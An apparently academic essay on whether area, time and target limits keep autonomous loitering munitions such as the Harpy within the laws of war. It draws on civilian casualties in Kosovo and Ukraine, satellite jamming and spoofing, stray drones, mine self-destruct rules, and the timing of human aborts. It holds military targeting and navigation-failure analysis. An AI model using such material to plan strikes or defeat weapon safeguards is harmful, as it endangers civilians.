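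NATO made a similar mistake with a much narrower target. On the night of 13 May 1999, its aircraft dropped ten bombs on a site near the Kosovo village of Korisa. NATO said it had known of command posts in the area since late April, and that the pilot had seen the silhouettes of vehicles before attacking. It also believed no civilians were left there. The attack killed as many as 87 civilians, most of them refugees, and wounded about 60. The ICTY committee thought the civilians were refugees on their way home, people Yugoslav forces had gathered as human shields, or some of both. It accepted that the site was a legitimate military objective. NATO may therefore have been right about the type of target but badly wrong about whether civilians were in the area. A NATO general conceded that a pilot could not have seen anyone asleep in a house.

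In Ukraine, short-range drones have made a strip along both sides of the front so dangerous that soldiers call it a "kill zone". Danielle Bell, head of the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, said that the drones had made many areas near the front "effectively uninhabitable", but people were still living in some of them. A commander might wrongly assume that anyone still moving there was a soldier. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, compared with 226 killed and 1,528 injured in 2024, according to the mission's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026). Counting all weapons, 63% of civilian casualties in 2025 occurred in front-line areas.

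Civilian deaths from short-range drones rose again in 2026. The drones killed 418 civilians between January and June, 200 more than in the same months of 2025, according to NTB's *FN melder om kraftig økning i sivile tap i Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report that cites the UN's human rights office. That is about 70 a month, compared with an average of 48 in 2025. In October they killed another 68 and injured 380. These are minimum figures, because the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine counts only casualties it can verify and has little access to territory under Russian occupation.

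The figures show that civilians remain in places that a commander might be tempted to treat as empty. They do not measure how well autonomous weapons perform, because a pilot watching live video flies most short-range drones. The pilots probably saw many of these civilians before killing them, and probably targeted some deliberately. Kullab (2026), in *UN aid chief warns Russian drones threaten civilians and aid work*, reports on the increasing use of drones against civilians and aid workers.

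People aged 60 or over make up a quarter of Ukraine's population but accounted for more than 45% of the civilians killed in front-line areas in 2025. Older people make up a large share of those who stay in front-line villages, and their presence brings other civilians into the danger zone. On 25 December 2025, a short-range drone hit a car carrying volunteers who were evacuating people from Kostiantynivka, killing one aid worker and injuring two others. Evacuations reduce the number of civilians on the roads, but they also send rescuers in for a while. Residents of Russian-occupied towns in Kherson region were living in severe humanitarian conditions in 2026, according to OSCE/ODIHR's *Civilian casualties rise sharply in Ukraine* (2026).

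The people who remain may also gather. On 2 November 2026, several bombs hit a school and its underground shelter in Komyshuvakha, in south-eastern Ukraine, where civilians had come to collect aid. According to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026), Ukrainian authorities put the death toll at 72, and UN monitors had confirmed by mid-November that dozens of the dead were civilians. As on a market day, the usual number of people at the school would have been a poor guide to the risk to civilians.

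Getting most people to leave reduces the risk to civilians but does not eliminate it. In a town of 10,000 people spread evenly over ten square kilometres, a strike that can hurt anyone within 100 metres would have about 31 people within its reach on average. If 95% of the residents leave, the average falls to 1.6, but 500 people remain in the town. The commander still has to weigh each possible strike, and has less information than before, because those who stay may spend much of the day in cellars.

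Civilians who ignore an order to leave are still civilians in law. They lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and staying at home does not count as taking part. Under Additional Protocol I, anyone whose status is in doubt must be treated as a civilian. The law requires attackers to warn people before an attack where circumstances permit, but they must still verify the target and weigh the harm to those who stayed.

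### Open sea and remote air defences

Defenders of the limits can answer that people lived in all of these places before the fighting. Nobody lives on the open sea, and some air-defence radars stand in deserts or on barren coasts far from any village. Such areas are naturally empty rather than evacuated, so they have no residents who might stay behind or return. I expect most critics would accept this for at least some stretches of ocean.

 

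However, the empty water has to extend well beyond the search area. A merchant ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 83 kilometres in three hours. To be sure that no such ship will enter a search area with a radius of 10 kilometres during a three-hour search, the commander needs to know about all shipping within 93 kilometres of its centre, an area about 86 times as large as the search area. For a 20-minute search, it is less than four times as large. Large merchant ships broadcast their positions, which makes them easier to track, but small boats often don't, and a crew can switch the transponder off. Nearly all merchant ships also use navigation radar, so a weapon that homes in on radar signals needs a target profile that excludes theirs.

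A second weapon could also endanger civilian ships on their way to rescue a sunken warship's survivors. A cap of one strike helps here because the commander has to look again before launching another weapon.

Air defences are less reliably far from civilians than targets at sea, because armies usually put them near something worth defending. Other parts of the air defence network may be even closer to civilians than the radars. In Yugoslavia, according to NATO, military radio relays often shared sites with television transmitters, and much of the commercial telephone system also carried military traffic. A line of radars along a desert border would be a suitable target for an autonomous weapon, but the same army's radars around its capital would not. The attacker can choose which radars to attack with a Harpy, but not where the enemy puts them.

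Current military practice only partly supports the reply. Armed forces use most autonomous weapons where there are no civilians, but the ICRC reports that many of these weapons are fixed in place and that human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Their record shows that limits combined with supervision can work in areas without civilians, but not that limits would be enough without supervision.

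The reply does succeed against the arrival of civilians, though, if the margin is wide enough and the search short enough. In an uninhabited desert there is no hospital yard for the radar to drive into, refugees are very unlikely to stop beside a launcher, and a commander can probably list every civilian transmitter within range. But a ceasefire is as much of a problem there as anywhere else, and so is an advance by the attacker's own troops, who may capture the radar while the weapon is still circling. A commander who launches there while negotiators are close to a deal needs a time limit that expires before they can reach one.

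## Whether weapons stay inside their limits

The argument's fourth premise is that the weapon stays within the area and time its commander sets. Even when the commander has found an empty stretch of desert and set a short search, the weapon may stray into a town 20 kilometres away or keep searching after its time has run out.

A weapon can keep to a time limit more easily than an area limit because timing requires only a clock. A cheap quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses about two-thirds of a second in nine hours, and an enemy cannot jam it. To keep to an area limit, a weapon has to compare its position with a stored boundary, and an enemy can interfere with how it measures that position.

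### How a weapon works out its position

A satellite navigation receiver measures how long radio signals take to arrive from at least four satellites, and calculates its position from the delays. A timing error of a millionth of a second changes the measured distance to a satellite by about 300 metres. The signals travel some 20,000 kilometres and are extremely faint when they arrive, so a modest transmitter nearby can drown them out, which is called jamming. In spoofing, the transmitter imitates the satellites with false timings, and the receiver calculates a wrong position.

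Inertial sensors need no outside signal. They measure every acceleration and turn, and a computer adds these up to estimate how far the weapon has moved since its last known position. Small measurement errors also add up, so the estimate drifts away from the true position. A common benchmark for a good aircraft system is a drift of one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) per hour, and a cheap expendable weapon may well drift faster.

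The table applies that rate to a weapon that should search a circle with a radius of 5 kilometres but has lost its satellite signal. It assumes that the error grows steadily in one direction. The last column shows how far from the centre the weapon could still strike without risking a hit outside the circle, if its software allowed for the possible error.

| Time since last satellite fix | Position error | Share of the searched ground that is inside the boundary | Safe radius |
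|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1.9 km | 77% | 3.1 km |
| Two hours | 3.7 km | 54% | 1.3 km |
| Three hours | 5.6 km | 33% | None |
| 5.4 hours | 10 km | 0% | None |

A weapon that shrinks its own search area in this way would have to stop after about 2.7 hours without a satellite signal. The design is sensible, but public accounts do not show whether the Harpy uses it.

Some weapons, such as cruise missiles, can correct the drift by measuring the rise and fall of the terrain with a radar altimeter and matching the profile to a stored map, or by comparing a camera image with stored pictures. Neither method depends on satellites, but both need distinctive ground, and open sea and flat desert offer very little of it. A weapon therefore has the fewest ways to check its position when someone jams satellite signals in the same places where a commander can most easily judge every strike in advance.

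Spoofing is worse than jamming because a jammed receiver can detect that it has lost the signal, and designers can program the weapon to abort when that happens. If a false signal makes the weapon calculate its position as 5 kilometres west of its true one, it will search an area 5 kilometres too far east while passing every internal check of its position against the boundary. A computer can compare the satellite position with the inertial one and reject a sudden jump of 5 kilometres. A false signal that shifts the position by one metre per second is harder to distinguish from ordinary drift, and after an hour it has moved the search area by 3.6 kilometres. Encrypted military signals and antennas that ignore transmissions from the ground make both jamming and spoofing harder, but not impossible.

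Peacetime trials will tend to miss this problem. The ICRC points out that hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures are less common in peacetime, and concludes that armed conflict makes autonomous weapons "inherently less reliable".

### The missile that hit a house near Sofia

On 28 April 1999, a Yugoslav radar locked on to a NATO fighter, which fired a HARM anti-radiation missile in self-defence. NATO's spokesman said the missile strayed after the radar was turned off. CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia* reports that it came down in a suburb of the Bulgarian capital, three miles from the city centre, and destroyed a house without hurting anyone. Hansard (1999) records a British minister telling Parliament that June that six missiles had fallen on Bulgaria since the conflict began. NATO admitted that five came from its aircraft, in error, and the sixth was probably Yugoslav.

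Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* speculated that the radar's crew had deliberately provoked the shot near the border and then switched the radar off. They said that without a signal, the missile would have flown its full range of 30 miles before falling. That figure is probably too low, because the house was 30 miles inside Bulgaria according to the same article and 40 miles according to CBS News. A diagram in the article lists a range of 50 miles, which fits those distances better.

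The missile almost certainly had no programmed boundary. *Raytheon HDAM takes HARM new heights* (AIN, 2008), an aviation news report on a later upgrade, describes the standard HARM as a missile that will "target radars over a wide area". The upgrade added satellite navigation so that a crew could confine the missile to one zone or keep it out of another.

A boundary of that kind might not have saved the house, because the missile had lost its target and came down in Bulgaria without attacking a radar there. A commander needs to limit both where a weapon may look for targets and where it may hit the ground. The HARM's successor, the AARGM, also has the second kind of limit. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, it uses satellite and inertial navigation to establish "Missile Impact Zones and Missile Avoidance Zones" in order to reduce fratricide, meaning attacks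 on one's own side. The extended-range version builds on the same capability, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and Northrop Grumman Conduct New AARGM-ER Live-Fire Test* (2026).

Crews normally set these zones before take-off. Slides from the maker, published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, list them under pre-flight planning, next to the rules of engagement. AFCEA, an association for military electronics, describes how a crew could let the missile attack targets on one side of a road while avoiding a hospital directly opposite. For this to work, the missile's estimate of its position must be accurate to within a few metres. If that estimate drifted by one nautical mile per hour, a missile relying on inertial sensors alone could be off by about 140 metres after a 4.5-minute flight, though errors usually build up more slowly at first. The missile may therefore need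 a satellite signal to avoid the hospital.

A boundary has worked in at least one public test. In 2014 an F-16 fired an upgraded HARM at a transmitter while a similar one was radiating inside an exclusion zone, and the missile hit the one outside the zone, according to Military Embedded Systems' *U.S. Air Force completes flight test* (2014). One success shows that the design can work but gives almost no information about how often it fails. To establish with 95% confidence that a boundary fails less than once in 1,000 launches, a tester would need about 3,000 launches without a failure. Nobody test-fires that many expensive missiles, so armed forces have to rely mostly on simulation and trials of individual components.

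### Drones that crossed borders in 2025 and 2026

Far more weapons have gone astray in the war in Ukraine than in the Kosovo campaign, because both sides send drones long distances through heavy jamming. Most of these drones fly to fixed coordinates or have a remote operator, so they are not autonomous weapons, but they depend on the same kinds of navigation.

The most instructive case began on the afternoon of 4 June 2026, when Ukraine lost contact near Sevastopol with four naval drones heading for the eastern Black Sea. The next morning one of them was lying beside a berth in the Romanian port of Constanța, at least 250 kilometres to the west. Agerpres' *MApN* (2026), a news agency report of what Ukraine told the Romanian defence ministry, gives Russian electronic warfare as the most likely cause. Romanian officials learned of a floating object at 6:20. At 9:54 the Ukrainian navy warned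 them that the drones would blow themselves up and gave the expected times. Romania evacuated the berth, and the drone exploded at 10:27 without casualties. The other three exploded at sea over the next few hours.

The time limit on these drones worked, but it caused an explosion in a foreign port because Ukraine had no contact with them and could not cancel the self-detonation. A time limit that detonates the weapon is safe only if the weapon is somewhere it can explode without doing harm when the time runs out.

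The drones probably had no area limit, because Romania asked for one afterwards. Its defence minister wanted Ukraine to program naval drones to destroy themselves 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from the Romanian coast, according to Militarnyi's *Romania Calls for Ukrainian Naval Drones to Self-Destruct Near Its Waters* (2026). *Romania in talks with Ukraine to prevent further drone-related incidents* (Dumitrescu, 2026) reported that by July the two countries were discussing a protocol for this. The request is reasonable, but such a limit can fail if the drone miscalculates its position. To cover 250 kilometres by 6:20, the drone must have averaged at least 13 kilometres an hour, much faster than a current would carry it, so its engine was probably running for most of the way. If jamming had also cut off its satellite navigation, and its inertial navigation had drifted by one nautical mile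 per hour, its calculated position would have been wrong by 28 kilometres after 15 hours, more than the whole 12-mile margin. The drone could then have reached the quay while its calculated position was still outside Romanian waters.

All four drones failed together. If each had an independent one-in-100 chance of straying, the chance of all four straying would have been one in 100 million. A jammer affects every weapon within its reach, so a commander who sends eight Harpies cannot assume that the other seven will stay in the area if one leaves it.

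Ukrainian drones have repeatedly come down in the Baltic states. One crashed in Lithuania on 23 March 2026 during an attack on the Russian oil terminal at Primorsk. Two days later another fell in Latvia, and a third hit the chimney of a power station at Auvere in Estonia. The Polish research centre OSW considers Russian electronic warfare the likely cause in all three countries (*The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, 2026). When another Ukrainian drone entered Estonia on 19 May, there were reports of satellite spoofing as well as jamming (The Aviationist, *Russian Stray Drone Hits Romanian Apartment Building*, 2026).

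Drones were still straying into Baltic airspace in November. At least four did so on one night, and one of the warnings to take shelter covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). On 27 November a drone briefly crossed into Latvia. The Latvian military sent up an interceptor but could not identify where the drone came from (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

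Damage, as well as jamming, can carry a weapon outside its limits. On 29 May 2026 a Russian drone hit a block of flats in the Romanian city of Galați and injured two people (PBS, *Russian drone targeting Ukraine crashes into Romanian apartment building*, 2026). Investigators identified it from the wreckage as a Geran-2, a one-way attack drone (Romanian Ministry of National Defence, *Press release No. 112*, 2026). Ukrainian air defences had apparently hit it over the Danube before it veered off (Aris, *Russian drone struck by Ukrainian air defences crashes into Romanian apartment block*, 2026). Its navigation system may have been giving a correct position until the crash, but a software boundary cannot contain a weapon that no longer steers. The Harpy risks similar damage because its usual target, an air-defence radar, tends to have anti-aircraft crews nearby.

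It can also be unclear whether a weapon strayed or was sent outside its limits on purpose. Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, and investigators found Polish SIM cards in some of them, according to Militarnyi's *Local SIM Cards Found in Russian Drones That Entered Poland* (2026). A local SIM card could help a drone communicate over Polish networks, which suggests that someone planned for the drone to be in Poland, but it doesn't prove that all of the drones were meant to cross the border. If users can blame jamming for any strike outside the limits, the limits become less useful for holding anyone responsible.

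| Case | Likely cause | Programmed boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Sofia, April 1999 | Target radar switched off | Almost certainly none |
| Poland, September 2025 | Disputed, possibly deliberate | Not publicly known |
| Baltic states, March 2026 | Electronic warfare | Not publicly known |
| Galați, May 2026 | Damage from air defences | Not publicly known |
| Constanța, June 2026 | Electronic warfare | Probably none, but a timer |

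None of these cases is a documented failure of a programmed boundary, but they show that the navigation a boundary depends on has repeatedly gone wrong in this war. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because both sides launch thousands of long-range drones and neither publishes how many go astray. The share could be small. One could argue that these cases are boundary failures anyway, because a drone sent to fixed coordinates already has the tightest possible area limit, a single point, and these drones missed it by a long way.

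A stray Harpy would be less dangerous than a stray missile in one respect, since it attacks only if it detects a matching radar. Over most of Estonia it would presumably find none and eventually run out of fuel, so the target profile would prevent an attack even though the area limit had failed. But this protection would have been weak in Bulgaria in 1999, because the Bulgarian and Yugoslav armies used the same types of Soviet-made air-defence systems. A Harpy that strayed over that border could have found a matching radar in a country that was not at war. A commander who launches near a neutral state therefore has to consider the radars across the border, even if the boundary carefully excludes them.

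### Mines that should stop working on time

Mines provide the longest record of how limits on duration work in practice. They strike without anyone judging the individual target, and states have tried for more than a century to limit how long they stay active.

The first rules covered sea mines. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 drifted for years afterwards and killed several hundred Chinese sailors and fishermen, according to China's delegation at the Hague peace conference of 1907. The conference adopted a convention that forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. This works much like a time limit that starts when a weapon is activated. It also limits the area, since a mine drifting in a two-knot current travels only 3.7 kilometres in an hour.

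The convention sets something like a pure area limit for anchored mines. Such a mine may stay active indefinitely, but it must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring. The convention does not say how reliable the mechanism has to be, and it let states that lacked suitable mines delay compliance. The mechanism still fails, as it did in September 2022, when a mine that had drifted from its place exploded against a Romanian minehunter in the Black Sea. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for the mines adrift there.

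On land, the strictest figures are in Amended Protocol II to the CCW, which states adopted in 1996. These figures apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance, and to those that soldiers lay by hand outside marked and guarded areas. Each mine must have a self-destruction mechanism that blows it up after a set time, and no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each must also have a backup called self-deactivation, which leaves the mine unable to explode once an essential part, usually the battery, has run down. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

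If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may lawfully remain after 30 days, and up to ten may still work after 120. The backup, self-deactivation, can therefore fail in only 1% of those 1,000 mines. That is plausible because a battery runs down by itself, whereas self-destruction needs a timer, a detonator and a charge to work after the mine has hit the ground. But a mine with a dead battery still contains explosive and looks the same as a live one, so somebody still has to clear the field.

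### Failure rates in tests and in the field

The best-known comparison between a promised failure rate and what clearance workers found comes from the Gulf War of 1991. American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines, most of them anti-vehicle. The Pentagon said about one in 10,000 would fail to self-destruct, which would have left about 12. But a contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported well over a thousand, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US General Accounting Office, the auditor for Congress.

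That is at least 100 times the expected number, and it comes from only a fraction of the ground. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Protocol's percentages apply only to activated mines, and some of these mines may never have armed after landing. A mine that never armed may be fairly safe to step on. Even so, the Pentagon's figure was a poor guide to what clearance workers would face.

The M85, an Israeli bomblet that artillery shells scatter over an area, shows a similar gap. One version has a self-destruct fuze, and its backers claimed that about 1% would be left unexploded. Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern, who studied strike sites in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war for the charity Norwegian People's Aid, estimated about 10%. Unlike mines, bomblets are meant to explode on impact, but the self-destruct fuze was also meant to ensure that nothing dangerous stayed behind.

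A failure rate measured in peacetime is better treated as a minimum, because soldiers in battle fire old stock, at angles and from distances that testers did not try, into mud, sand and trees. These differences would also affect a loitering munition, although it does not have to survive a landing before its timer works.

### The 1997 ban and the dispute over short-lived mines

Less than two years after adopting the Protocol's figures, most states had decided that limiting how long anti-personnel mines stay active was not enough. In December 1997, 122 of them signed a convention in Ottawa that bans these mines, including self-destructing ones. Shortly before, at the negotiations in Oslo, the United States had asked for an exception for its short-lived anti-personnel mines when packed with anti-vehicle mines. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not sign.

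The negotiators' main reason was that a large share of the victims were civilians. A pressure of 5 to 15 kilograms sets off a typical anti-personnel mine, so a child can trigger it as well as a soldier. Self-destruction shortens the danger but does not protect a child who walks into the field on the first day. Negotiators also wanted a simple rule. If rich countries could keep expensive mines with timers, poorer ones would have had less reason to give up cheap ones. The ICRC had also collected evidence that anti-personnel mines were of limited military use.

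The ban on anti-personnel mines does not cover anti-vehicle mines. These usually need a load of more than 100 kilograms, so a person on foot seldom sets one off, and armies valued them more for stopping tanks. They still kill people in buses and on tractors. The Protocol requires self-destruction for scattered anti-vehicle mines only "to the extent feasible", and a proposal to apply the 30-day and 120-day limits to them failed in Geneva in 2006 because states could not reach consensus.

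States evidently gave more weight to what could set a mine off, and to its military value, than to how long it lasted. An anti-personnel mine that lasts four hours is illegal for every party to the convention, while an anti-vehicle mine laid by hand may last for decades. This suggests that many governments would object to an autonomous weapon whose target profile includes people, even if it searched only for a short time.

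Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they would leave the ban, citing the threat from Russia. The three Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Ukraine told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the convention has no provision for suspension and a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends. All five states that left are still parties to Amended Protocol II, so its limits of 30 and 120 days, which hardly mattered for them under the ban, now govern any anti-personnel mines they scatter.

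American policy on anti-personnel mines has changed with almost every president. In 2020 the first Trump administration allowed "non-persistent" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, anywhere in the world. President Biden restricted them to the Korean peninsula in 2022, but in November 2024 he agreed to send some to Ukraine. Officials said that these mines need a battery to explode, and that they become inert within a preset period of four hours to two weeks. In December 2025 the Washington Post reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered an end to Biden's geographic restriction.

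Supporters of non-persistent mines argue that the ban was a response to mines that maimed people decades after a war, and that a mine that is dead in two weeks does not cause that harm. This is a strong point if the backup works as designed, because a battery will not last 20 years. Opponents answer that the mine is as indiscriminate as any other while it is live, that mines have failed in the field more often than promised, and that dead mines still have to be cleared. The figures from Kuwait justify their doubts about self-destruction. They are weaker evidence against self-deactivation, because a count of mines left on the ground does not show how many could still explode.

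### How far mines resemble a Harpy

A person activates a mine or a Harpy and leaves, and a sensor later triggers the strike without anyone judging it. For human control, this is the most important feature the two weapons share. Limits set in advance were not enough for mines, and anyone who thinks such limits are always enough has to explain why.

Part of the answer is that armed forces have used mines much less restrictively than other autonomous weapons, as the ICRC notes. Another part is the target profile. A particular type of radar signal is far more selective than weight on a pressure plate, so a Harpy will not attack a child who walks underneath it. Mines also stay within their area better than any aircraft, unless a flood moves them. When the Kakhovka dam in southern Ukraine collapsed in June 2023, the water carried mines downstream into places that nobody had mined.

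Mines and the Harpy differ most in what happens when a timer fails. A mine with neither a working timer nor a fuze that stops working when its battery dies can wait for decades. A Harpy runs out of fuel, so its search ends within about nine hours even if its electronics never stop it, though an unexploded 15-kilogram warhead may be left on the ground.

On the farm track, the average chance of civilians being present was about 4% for a one-hour search and 14% for a nine-hour one. If a one-hour timer failed in one flight out of ten, the failure rate the Protocol allows for self-destruction, and the weapon then searched until its fuel ran out at nine hours, the overall chance would rise only from 4% to about 5%.

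## Adding a human abort or onboard detection of civilians

Even a weapon that never leaves its area and always stops on time can kill refugees who arrived after launch. It might help to have a person watch the attack and be able to call it off, or to give the weapon a sensor so that it can detect civilians and break off the attack itself.

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Under Article 57, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or is specially protected, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The article places the duties to verify targets and choose weapons carefully on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but it does not specify who must cancel one.

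Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, concludes that the duty to cancel an attack also binds the soldiers who carry it out. He gives the example of a tank driver who is ordered to destroy a bridge and notices fleeing civilians sheltering under it. The driver must at least hold fire until the civilians have left or superiors confirm the order in light of the new facts. The Canadian Armed Forces' rules for soldiers, in *Chapter 5*, likewise require them to cancel or suspend an attack if they become aware that the target is protected.

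The duty can continue after a weapon is in the air. On 18 April 1999, six days after the bombs hit the train at Grdelica, NATO told reporters about a pilot who had launched a weapon at an enemy radar, then noticed a church nearby, steered the weapon away and let it explode in the woods. NATO had an obvious interest in telling this story that week, but it shows that an abort can make up for something the pilot did not know at launch, since the church was already there. A Harpy that found the same radar would have hit it, unless the commander had known about the church and excluded that location.

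The words "becomes apparent" are hard to apply to weapons that send back no pictures. A crew that launches a Harpy in its autonomous mode may never learn that a family has stopped beside the target radar. Read alone, the rule would favour attackers who choose weapons that don't let them see whether civilians are present.

### Choosing a weapon that nobody can recall

When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the duty to cancel applies only to people who have the authority and practical possibility to cancel the attack. This limit is hard to dispute for a shell in flight, and Jensen also accepts that some attacks cannot be cancelled once they have begun. On this reading, a commander who has launched a Harpy does not break the duty when refugees arrive, because the weapon cannot be stopped.

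But the commander also chose the Harpy, and Article 57 separately requires all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have made feasible. If the attacker could have reduced civilian harm by using a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, the rules may require that weapon. Between two autonomous weapons, the attacker may have to choose the one that a person can quickly deactivate.

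The ICRC also holds that a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. This seems right, because a timer does not respond to anything that happens near the target. The ICRC does not reject every weapon that nobody can recall, but it would require such weapons to have an effective self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism with a backup, much like the mines that the CCW regulates.

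Jensen finds little else in the law to restrict autonomous weapons, but he writes that all of them must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using evidence that they receive from outside or gather themselves. He does not explain why they need this ability when a shell does not. The best reason is probably that far more can change during a nine-hour search than during a shell's flight. A Harpy in its autonomous mode would struggle to meet his requirement. It breaks off when the radar stops transmitting, but it cannot take in evidence about civilians.

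Lawyers also disagree about how far the duty to choose a better weapon goes. Quéguiner argues that no state has to buy the most precise weapons on the market, but that it must use those already in its arsenal when this is practically possible. He acknowledges that most legal writers disagreed and left the choice to the armed forces. Some objected that such a duty would hold rich armies to a higher standard than poor ones. He replies that what is "feasible" already depends on what each side has. His argument is about precision, but it extends naturally to weapons that a person can recall. An army would then have to justify sending a Harpy only if it also had Harops.

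There may be a good justification for leaving out a human abort. The ICRC defines a feasible precaution as one that is practically possible given all the circumstances, including military ones. Its *Precautions in attack* acknowledges that people disagree about what this covers, and that the importance and urgency of destroying a target can affect what is feasible. The enemy may be jamming the data link, or the target radar may transmit for only a few seconds at a time. Sari argues that human involvement can slow an attack until the military advantage almost disappears, so he would sometimes let a machine verify the target alone.

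Sari also accepts that, other things being equal, people must take part when they can feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine can. Much of his disagreement with the ICRC is therefore about the facts of the particular attack. A commander who says that an abort was not feasible should be able to show that the enemy was likely to jam the link during that attack, not just that enemies sometimes jam links.

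### How an abort works

To abort an attack by a loitering munition, an operator has to see the target and its surroundings. A camera on the aircraft sends video by radio to the operator's ground station. If something is wrong, the operator sends back a command to abort, and the aircraft has to pull out of its dive in time. The Harop works this way, and its operator also has to order the dive.

The published figures for the Harpy, which shares the Harop's airframe, give an idea of the time available to abort an attack. A vertical dive from 15,000 feet at 225 knots takes about 40 seconds. Suppose a radio signal takes one second each way, the operator needs four seconds to notice a new arrival and three to decide, and the aircraft needs three to turn away. The abort then takes 12 seconds, during which the aircraft travels about 1,400 metres, so it comes too late for anyone who arrives in the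 last 12 seconds of the dive.

That window is tiny compared with a nine-hour search. On the farm track, where civilians arrive once every ten hours on average, the chance of an arrival during those 12 seconds is about 0.03%. Without an operator, the average chance of civilians being there at the time of the strike was 14%. If an operator overlooks one group in five, about 2.8% remains, nearly all of it due to inattention, so a faster link would barely reduce it. CNA's finding that people often enter a target area unnoticed, even with an operator watching, is therefore more worrying than a second or two of delay.

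An operator may also have too many weapons to watch. If eight aircraft dive at eight radars within 40 seconds and one operator needs ten seconds to inspect each target, four aircraft will strike targets the operator has not inspected. This could easily happen in a large attack on an air-defence system, when many radars switch on together. If each strike needed the operator's approval, those four aircraft would keep circling instead of attacking.

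The Mini Harpy shows how hard it is to combine human control with speed. When IAI announced it, the company promised operators "control up to the last moment, including cessation of attack at any stage", as Janes reported. But an IAI executive, Boaz Levy, said it was designed for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time, and that it destroys them within seconds. An operator would hardly have time to check a farmyard for civilians.

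The Mini Harpy's camera may let an operator check a target even after its crew has switched the radar off. The radar seeker could find the place, and the operator could then examine the vehicle on video. IAI says that the weapon can strike targets that are not transmitting, and that it can abort and attack again. Waiting for a person to look would therefore not always mean losing the target, although a mobile radar might drive away. IAI now gives the weapon's endurance as "at least 80 minutes", down from the 120 minutes it first announced, so the time for second attempts is short. The Mini Harpy can also operate autonomously, so an army that buys it need not have anyone watching the video.

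Most makers advertise a two-way link and an abort function, but Bode and Watts doubt that these always give operators real control. That depends on details brochures seldom cover, such as how many weapons each operator watches and for how long.

### Why Britain added a laser seeker to Brimstone

The British Brimstone missile is the best-known case of an armed force adding human control to a weapon that could find its own targets. There is solid evidence that the change was made, but weaker evidence for the usual explanation that it was made because of the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

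Brimstone was designed to attack massed Soviet tanks. Its radar seeker finds vehicles without anyone keeping a laser pointed at them. A 2006 briefing published by NDIA lists "Autonomous / Fire and Forget" and "Minimum Crew Workload" among its requirements. The missile entered service with the Royal Air Force in March 2005. Two years later the air force urgently requested a laser seeker and better software, according to CSIS, a research institute in Washington. The RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* dates the missile's first operational use to 2009, after the upgrade.

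Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* gives the fullest account of the reason. It explains that the rules required a person to watch the attack until impact, because a school bus full of children looks much like a pickup truck full of insurgents to the missile's radar. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018), a manufacturer's brochure, advertises an operator in the loop "to meet restrictive rules of engagement". The two accounts agree, but they come from the trade press and the seller, and neither quotes the rules.

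The usual explanation is probably right, but there was probably also a second reason for the laser mode. MBDA describes it as a way to attack stationary targets that reflect little or no radar. Insurgents without tanks offer many such targets, so the air force would have had a use for the laser even under looser rules.

Britain kept the autonomous mode. The upgraded missile can use either kind of guidance, and in Libya in 2011 the air force fired its first radar-guided salvo in combat. NATO had located a large group of armoured vehicles near Sebha, and Tornado aircraft fired about two dozen missiles, each meant to home in on a separate vehicle. The crews saw seven or eight vehicles burning afterwards. The aircraft had gone there because of reports that troops were shelling civilians, but the mission summary does not record how far the vehicles were from civilians. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2025)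 still lists fire-and-forget attacks as one of three modes.

The same air force thus insisted on a human watching in one war but did without one against a particular group of armoured vehicles in Libya. It already knew those vehicles were there, whereas a Harpy's crew may not know whether any radar is present. Brimstone is also easy to watch because its flight is short. Its range at the time was 12 kilometres, which takes about 35 seconds to cover at the speed of sound. Its success with a human in the loop is therefore weak evidence that an operator could stay alert through a search of several hours.

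### Permission that lapses unless someone renews it

If the enemy jams the link, an abort command does not arrive and the attack goes ahead. Designers can instead permit the weapon to strike for a short period, such as 20 minutes, and require a new message to extend it. If no message arrives, the weapon stops looking for targets when the period ends. Some trains work in a similar way, braking automatically if the driver releases a handle.

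| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | If the enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|
| Operator must approve each strike | No strike | No strike |
| Operator can only abort | The weapon can strike | The weapon can strike |
| Operator must renew permission | The weapon can strike until permission lapses | The weapon can strike until permission lapses |
| No link | The weapon can strike until its time or fuel runs out | No difference |

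Renewable permission would work for a ceasefire called at short notice. If leaders agree at 2:00 to a ceasefire that begins at 2:30, and the commander immediately stops renewing a weapon's 20-minute permission to attack, the permission lapses by 2:20 at the latest, even if the enemy is jamming every frequency.

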